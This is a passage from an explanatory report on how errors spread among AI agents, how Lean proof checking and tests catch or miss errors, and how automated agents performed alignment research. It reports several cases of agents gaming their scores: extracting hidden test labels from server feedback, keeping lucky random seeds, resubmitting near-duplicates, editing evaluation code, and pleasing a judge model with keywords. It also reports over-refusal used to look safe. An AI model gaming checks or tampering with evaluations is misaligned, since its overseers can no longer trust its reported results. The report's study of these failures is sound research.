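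Xu and colleagues also tested replacing the discussion with a summary. They condensed the agent's conclusions into a short statement of beliefs and gave the agent only that statement in a new conversation. When the summary replaced an ordinary discussion, GPT-5's shift rate fell from 27% to 3%, Claude 3.5 Haiku's hardly changed (53% to 49%), and Llama 3.1-8B's rose from 62% to 85%. So a summary can weaken or strengthen a false claim's influence, depending on the model.

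The corresponding results for the role-playing groups are harder to trust because the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-5 has a shift rate of 1.67% in these groups but an overall error rate of 39.33%. It got 17.63% of the questions wrong when alone, so a shift that small should raise its error rate to at most 19%.

Ordinary groups became more persuasive as they grew, up to about seven agents. Role-playing groups were most persuasive with six, and agents facing role-playing groups of nine or more made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents found such large, well-coordinated groups suspicious and so thought harder.

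The other agents in this study argued for the wrong answer because they were prompted to. The results show how easily a group can talk an agent out of a correct answer, but not how often honest agents would do so by accident.

### How errors grow or fade over time

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, included groups that nobody had tampered with. Six agents, running three different models, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read some of each other's answers between rounds. The study treats false claims rather like an infection, and measures their growth with an amplification factor:

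AF = (rate of false claims in the last round) / (rate in the first round).

A factor above 1 means that discussion made things worse. Groups without interference had a factor of 0.94, so their errors decreased slightly. The factor was 1.28 when one compromised agent inserted false claims at the start. It reached 1.45 when Jamshidi biased the verifier, which judges whether claims have support, towards accepting false ones. As in Vaid's experiments, a bad check that agents relied on caused a lot of harm.

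Jamshidi also built a defence that gave less weight to unreliable agents, checked claims and excluded the worst agents. It cut the average rate of false claims under attack from 0.118 to 0.072. But when random errors affected 30% of the verifier's decisions, the rate was 0.119, about the same as with no defence. Without the defence, false claims became more common as the group grew from three agents to twelve and as the discussion grew from one round to ten.

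The directions of these effects are more credible than their sizes, because some of the paper's tables are inconsistent. The rate of false claims in undisturbed groups is 0.018 in one table and 0.006 in another. With the biased verifier, the round-by-round figures rise from 0.089 to 0.164, which would make the amplification factor 1.84 rather than 1.45.

### Does the type of question matter?

Xu and colleagues split their results by type of question, as did Jamshidi. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing error reinforcement across tasks. The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for ordinary groups, averaged across models.

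| Type of question | Wrong when alone | Shift rate after discussion | Shift rate after a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9% | 48% | 24% |
| Misconceptions and social cognition | 27% | 45% | 31% |
| Specialist knowledge | 29% | 59% | 50% |
| History, time and events | 50% | 52% | 40% |

Agents do not necessarily give way most on the questions they find hardest. Working alone, they got only 9% of the general knowledge questions wrong, but a group talked them out of nearly half of their correct answers. After a summary, they recovered more of those answers than in any other category. Agents did worst on specialist knowledge, both in keeping their correct answers and in recovering them.

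In groups without the defence, Jamshidi found an amplification factor of 1.41 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 1.25 on TriviaQA, which contains more ordinary trivia. Errors seem to grow more when the false answer is tempting. This is a weak reason to worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, where the wrong answer may look attractive to both agents and reviewers.

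But researchers could grade all these questions with an answer key. The question types differ in subject and in how tempting the mistakes are, but very little in how difficult the answers are to check. None of these studies compares, say, a coding error with a misreading of a red-teaming transcript, so they don't show how the ease of checking a claim affects whether agents share an error.

### Larger groups are more predictable, not more accurate

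Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, give a reason to be careful about assuming that a thousand agents who agree are more likely to be right than three who agree. They studied a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. Nobody asks the group to agree, but it usually settles on one word.

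The game shows how a small preference can become a consensus. It does not measure true or false beliefs, because neither word is correct. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no clear preference at first. The share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 60% for groups of 3 to 72% for groups of 10, 98% for groups of 100, and practically 100% for groups of 1,000.

To study groups this large, Flint and colleagues calculated how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate the encounters. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an existing preference, or create one where individuals had none. Agents based on Llama 3.1, for example, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the result became certain ranged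 from 2 to around 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, the group never settled.

Something similar could happen when agents choose between two interpretations of an experiment, although in that case they would also have evidence to guide them. If it did, repeating the discussion with new copies would not help much, because a large group would reach the same conclusion each time and the result would look like a successful replication. All the agents in each simulated population came from the same model. Agents that share training may also start with the same mistakes, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence.

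### When groups correct errors

Agents working together can also remove errors. Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which two agents gave more accurate answers after debating each other. In Jamshidi's experiments, even an undefended group made false claims at a slightly lower rate (0.118) than a single agent (0.131).

Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to blockchain, with each agent revising the earlier agents' text. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the agents removed some true details along with the false ones. The score for unsupported or incorrect claims was lower on well-grounded scientific topics than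 on more abstract ones.

However, the design makes it hard to credit this improvement to teamwork. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches that of the first agents in the chains, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches that of the third agents, so apparently GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third. LLaMA might score better on this measure whether or not it has anything to correct. Jamshidi and colleagues would need to vary the order of the models to separate the two explanations.

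Newer models seem better at spotting an unreliable source. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. This kind of correction requires a second report to compare, which an agent doesn't have when it reads a lone figure in the project notes.

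A second experiment tested whether a group would listen to a member who knew something important. Four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also knew facts that should have changed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so for most of the models, groups failed to use information their members already had. In a research team, the agent that ran a control experiment might be the only one that knows it crashed.

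Anthropic points out that agents need opposite habits in these two experiments. An agent that trusts others less will do better against a lying scout but may also ignore the one colleague who has noticed a problem. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they trained Llama 3.1-8B to resist false group memories. The rate at which it shifted towards false answers with role-playing groups fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the other agents were right, the model now abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever the group said. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training cut that figure to 1.1%, while the shift towards false answers was 21.5%. The researchers could balance the training set this way because they already knew which answers were true.

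## Code with tests and formal proofs

Research agents rarely have an answer key like the one Xu and colleagues used. For code and mathematics, though, a program can often check whether an agent's work is correct without anyone knowing the answer in advance. Other agents then build only on work the program has accepted.

Tests and proof checkers interrupt error reinforcement because their results do not depend on what the agents believe. In the AI Village, each agent that mentioned the missing contact list gave the others another reason to believe it existed. Repeating a false theorem, however, does not change a proof checker's result. Agents can still repeat the claim in chat, but it should not enter the accepted work unless the check is flawed or tests something other than what people intended.

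### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is a proof checked all the way down to the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Mathematicians' favourite program for this is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

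An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. An author who leaves a gap has to mark it with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for.

Lean's designers wanted a small kernel because a complicated one is more likely to contain mistakes. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), they were reacting partly to Coq, an older system in which interactions between complicated features had periodically let false proofs through. Everything outside the kernel, including the AI model that wrote the proof, can be unreliable, because at worst it produces a proof that the kernel rejects.

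The kernel therefore does the same calculation regardless of how many agents worked on a proof or how confident they are in it. If every copy of a model is inclined to make the same mistake, a reviewer that is another copy would probably miss it, but the faulty step would still be invalid when the kernel checks it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean source code, without a paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

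Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The code proves that exact statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
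- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, gives the details of many of these checks. One independent checker took about 28 minutes and another just over three. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and its copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so nobody had changed a definition there. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding agent, but also posted the files and commands that anyone needs to repeat them.

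People still had to judge the statement, which is short. It covers every complex number *s* and amounts to:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(*s*) = 1/2.

A number theorist can read this formal statement in a minute, although it also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function ζ. Loeffler and Stoll described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Mathematicians could therefore trust the result before anyone had understood the argument.

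### Proving the wrong statement

Not every formal statement is this safe. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

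A mistake in a formal statement is worse when it makes the statement too easy, because then an agent can prove it. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, documents such a mistake in a formal version of Erdős Problem 507, which concerns the smallest triangle formed by three distinct points in a set. The formal version used signed areas, which can be negative, and let one point serve as more than one corner. A "triangle" with two corners in the same place has zero area, however the points are arranged. A proof of the formal version therefore does not establish the intended geometric result.

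Karazoupis deliberately made a mistake of this type in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this rule to write a version of the conjecture in which 3 + 3 counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was a real solution only for 6.

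Accidental mistakes in formal statements are fairly common, even when people are careful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorem statements by hand and reviewed them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. The audits also showed that another seven papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which their theorems were false. The same researchers report that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of mis-stated problems by October 2026.

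AI reviewers caught what people had missed in that project, but the reverse also happens. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a library of formal results in statistical learning theory, where three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI working on them. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper sensibly recommends rechecking a statement after repeated failures to prove it, but this will not help when a statement is too easy to prove, because the agent succeeds and nobody gets a warning.

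Some statements are also very long once they include their definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Presumably a wrong definition would usually have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false.

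A reader can also be wrong about which theorem someone has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an internal model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. An agent that recorded the paper in its notes as "checked in Lean" would be falsely claiming that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

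In alignment, the hard part is likely to be stating what to prove. Mathematicians agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, even though no one has proved it. Researchers have no comparable definition of scheming or honesty, so if they had a formal proof that a model is honest, they would still argue about whether the proof used an adequate definition of honesty.

### Convincing proofs in prose

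Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and so do AI models. Errors in these proofs can be hard to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that after one false assertion, every later step may follow correctly from the one before. A reviewer who checks only a few steps will probably find nothing wrong. A similar problem arises when an agent designs a careful study around an invented result.

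OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. The company withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would almost certainly have rejected the step with the wrong sign, and the other two manuscripts could not then have relied on the argument. Three in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day.

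Mathematicians found many more errors when they refereed proofs closely. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs that three AI systems wrote for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. Two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs and found 24 separate errors in 13 of them. The researchers had already excluded a fourth system because its proofs contained so many errors. The failure rate among the 16 is not typical, because the project chose problems that no leading model could solve at the time, and models have improved a lot since.

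Asking more models to review a prose proof helps somewhat. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes giving promising arguments to two or three other models and asking them to find what is wrong. Their objections often save time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors are not independent.

Another mathematician compared the two methods on a single paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). Several independent AI reviews had found no gaps in its arguments. The mathematician then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise the paper in Lean, and within a day the attempt exposed gaps in two cases, which the model then repaired. About a week later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that parts of the formal version still relied on assumptions that were not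 in the paper. The same model could find the gaps once its proof had to pass Lean's kernel, but someone still had to compare the formal theorem with the written one.

A Lean proof does not always show that the written proof published with it is correct. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (2026) that the two do not correspond. An AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles, and the result may be a valid proof that differs from the written one. The formal theorem holds whether or not the two proofs match, but an agent that reuses an intermediate step from the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked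 it.

### What tests cover and miss

For most software, developers use tests instead of proofs. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, a function that calculates how often a model deceives its user should return 1.5% when 3 of 200 labelled transcripts contain deception. If it returns 3%, the test fails, even if the agent is sure the code works.

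Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. A function might pass every test and still count duplicate transcripts twice. Testing every input is usually impossible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so even a billion tests would cover almost none of them. A proof can cover every input, but only for the property that someone has written down.

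In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. METR (2026) estimated that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written contributions that had passed these tests. Four experienced maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. They were also given human-written patches as a baseline, according to LeadDev, a publication for software engineers. METR's estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency.

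Maintainers sometimes reject correct code because it is hard to read or does not fit the project. But according to The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors, where the agent had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. These cases matter most for error reinforcement, because the next agent will see a passing test and treat the problem as solved.

The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. They also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The result is stronger evidence about the tests than about the agents' abilities, because the tests came from well-maintained projects and still passed a lot of work that an expert would have sent back.

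Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI found that some tests in coding benchmarks are too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change rather than to accept any correct solution. An agent that solves the problem another way fails these tests, and may learn to guess which solution they accept.

### Large projects that agents build on checked work

When the check is good, agents can build on each other's work at a scale that people could not review. Tau Ceti is a library of formal mathematics with over 3 million lines. People choose its direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The library is a shared record like the project notes in earlier examples, but the kernel normally keeps false theorems out of it, although a wrong definition can still get in. If an agent defines a group incorrectly, other agents can prove hundreds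 of true theorems about the wrong object, and the kernel will accept them all.

AI can write formal proofs much faster than people can. People took about 20 work-years to write a formal proof, around 500,000 lines long, of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. According to Hales, Anthropic's AI-made formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, more than a million a day. Nobody could have read it as fast as it was written, so the project depended on an automatic check to tell finished work from work that only looked finished.

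Even an automatic check takes some effort when a proof is 13 million lines long. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Xena recounts that Buzzard would not make any claims about the proof until it compiled. It did so after Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof is still much less work than refereeing it by hand.

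### When the check itself is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it.

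De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Three days after Kumar's release, another researcher used the bug to write a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from "False", so the bug could have let through a proof of anything. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had a separate bug, which its developers had already fixed in the newest version.

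Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical of independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), because he knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past a kernel. De Moura argued that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed two different bugs and an outdated program. Later evidence favours de Moura. An OpenAI model specialised in security found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

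Lean's developers have since added more checkers. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. The official kernel checked that proof. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), this rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, where the same compiler bug is very unlikely. Both accept large proofs quickly, so a user can run several checkers and see whether they disagree.

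An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel works. A passing test suite shows only that the code is correct on the tested inputs, provided the expected outputs are right. Later readers may see only the word "verified", which doesn't tell them whether these conditions hold. A flawed check can then do more harm than no check, because its approval gives agents a reason to stop looking for errors. In Vaid's experiments, for example, acceptance by a faulty test spread cheating from agent to agent.

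Lean's users could rerun their stored proofs through the repaired kernel to see which failed. Correcting a research project is harder because agents may already have used a wrongly accepted result to choose their next experiments or interpret other findings, and no program can rerun those decisions.

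## Alignment research against a measurable score

Outside mathematics and software, the closest thing to an automatic check is often a score. An agent trying to make a model more honest can train it, run a benchmark that counts its lies, and see whether the count falls. Nobody has to follow the agent's reasoning, so it can try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a reviewer. But the benchmark is a proxy for honesty, so a better score doesn't guarantee a more honest model. Anthropic tried this kind of research on real alignment problems in two 2026 studies.

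### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, getting some wrong. The researchers then train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model may learn the weak model's mistakes, or it may learn the task the labels were meant to teach and become more accurate than the weak model.

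"Performance gap recovered", or PGR, measures how far the student gets:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

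In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent could freely propose ideas, write code and train models in its own sandbox, which did not contain the correct labels. It could send its student's predictions to a server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR each time.

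Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.97 would mean a student with 79.4% accuracy. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because two people working eight-hour days would have put in only 112 hours, and the researchers were improving existing methods rather than looking for new ones.

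Most of the agents' methods were fairly simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the solutions than they would have spent inventing them, which supports Leike's claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. They expect that if developers optimise only for results, agents will come up with ideas that are harder to verify.

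### Tricks that nobody predicted

Agents also raised the PGR in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a task about judging computer programs, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked.

Agents could also infer test labels from the server's scores. If an agent changes a single prediction and the PGR rises, the new prediction must be right. Agents used this to extract the labels of the five test examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

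Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified entries when they caught the agents cheating. Even so, the 0.97 is probably a little too high, because honest agents could also keep testing against the same examples until something scored well.

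Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in programming, where it relied on an ability that the student mostly lacked. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring, so the result is weak evidence about whether a better attempt would work. But it fits their view that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

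### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) expanded the work from one problem to ten, each a type of misbehaviour. For each type, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model. The agent could then train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

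The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore closes 75% of the gap. The overall result was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. A method that closed 75%, 75% and 0% would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

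| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
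| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the average human idea on deception closed 20% of the gap, but the best came much closer to the agents' result.

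The human researchers could not test and refine their ideas, while each team of agents picked its winner from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The best human and agent ideas for deception used the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. For deception, the agents' advantage may have come mostly from being able to test and refine their work. Starting a team from a human idea made no measurable difference across 30 runs.

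The methods passed three further tests. On a benchmark the agents never saw, models trained with each team's top method did better than the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The last test used Petri, an automated auditing tool that scores a model's worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models were safer than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

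In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best training set it produced in about 60 hours had roughly 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. The trial resembles the plan in which each agent helps align the next, but the evidence is weaker than in the main experiments because the agent was optimising its score on the same Petri audit used to measure its success.

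### What the agents shared

In both studies, agents posted findings to a forum and could reuse each other's code. The August teams also had a leaderboard and a survey of earlier research, written by four other agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Sharing may well have helped, but each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

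The agents also tended to settle on the same ideas. Without different starting points, Wen and colleagues' nine agents soon concentrated on a few approaches and made less progress, although their PGR was still almost three times the human baseline. In the August study, 98% of the proposals for sycophancy used one published technique. Giving the agents five different human ideas widened their search for jailbreak methods only for about the first 20 attempts and did not improve the result. Variety therefore helped in only one of the two studies, perhaps because the standard methods for the August problems were already good.

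Keeping agents apart stops them from copying each other's errors, but they might still converge in this way independently. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact repeated some of its own automated projects and found that separate groups of Claude agents arrived at the same strategies and made the same mistakes. For one project, the agents had to collect evidence that Claude was shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers. Two groups, using different Claude models, both calculated how much of a popular testing framework Claude had written and made this their main evidence, though nobody had suggested it.

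Neither Anthropic study tracked whether false findings on the forum misled other agents. The score would reveal some of these, since a method that does nothing will not raise it, but it would not reveal a wrong explanation of a method that works. Suppose an agent reports that its training made a model value honesty, when the model has actually learned to avoid certain phrases. Other agents could copy both the method and the explanation, and every improvement in the score would seem to confirm both.

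### How a score can rise without real progress

Some improvements in score are just luck. If 150 methods are equally good and random variation in the test has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will typically be about 5 points too high. In the August study, the monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of which involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better result. None of the 39 became a reported method. This kind of gaming is easy to miss. In one Arcadia Impact project, a researcher who knew the task well thought that all the agents had stayed focused, but one had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit the noise.

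Agents can also tamper with the measurement. In early runs of *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can train language models, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores. Another downloaded a model already trained to follow instructions instead of training the one it had.

A method may also fix only what the benchmark measures. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. Of two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). They repeated the test with three jailbreak benchmarks and 24 agents, and again the gains hardly carried over. This is good evidence for using several benchmarks, as the main experiments did.

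When an AI model grades the work, agents can learn which features raise their scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that detected a judge's bias towards certain keywords and wrapped every explanation in standard text full of them. The pass rate for good reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the reasoning had not improved.

Sometimes a model really does become safer on the measured behaviour but worse in another way. For a week, 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring version, which got 48.0 on the combined safety score, because it refused too many harmless requests. Every other version that scored above 21.6, the score of the best version they accepted, had the same problem. They had added a check for this in advance because refusing more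 requests is the easiest way to look safe, but they would have had no check for a side effect that nobody had thought of.

Checks for side effects can also be too coarse. In the main experiments, every winning method made its model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten failures. The test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, so all ten methods passed. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserved general capability, then changed this to "largely" preserved in the retitled paper.

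### Why held-out tests catch only part of this

A held-out test works well against an agent that has fitted its method to one set of questions, but less well if the new questions allow the same shortcut. Wen and colleagues expected separate test sets, with harder problems or problems from other sources, to expose methods that relied on quirks of the data. In mathematics and programming, those methods passed anyway. For example, choosing the most common answer will look like a general skill if that answer is usually right in both sets.

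Held-out tests also lose some of their value when researchers use them to choose a winner. Chen and colleagues picked the methods for their final tests partly by their held-out scores, so they relied on Petri as the independent test. For two failures, they also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winner reduced it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The improvement from the middle of the leaderboard to the top seems to have had little effect that the audit could detect, although four methods per failure are too few to be sure.

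Petri is a proxy too, with one version of Claude as both auditor and judge, and it can only test for failures that someone has described. A commenter on a post by Bowkis and colleagues argued that no amount of withheld data will reveal that researchers have framed the question wrongly. The commenter gave the example of aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when some aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers were measuring whether the automation met its specification, and human-factors researchers from outside had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing.

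### Leike's case for measurable alignment

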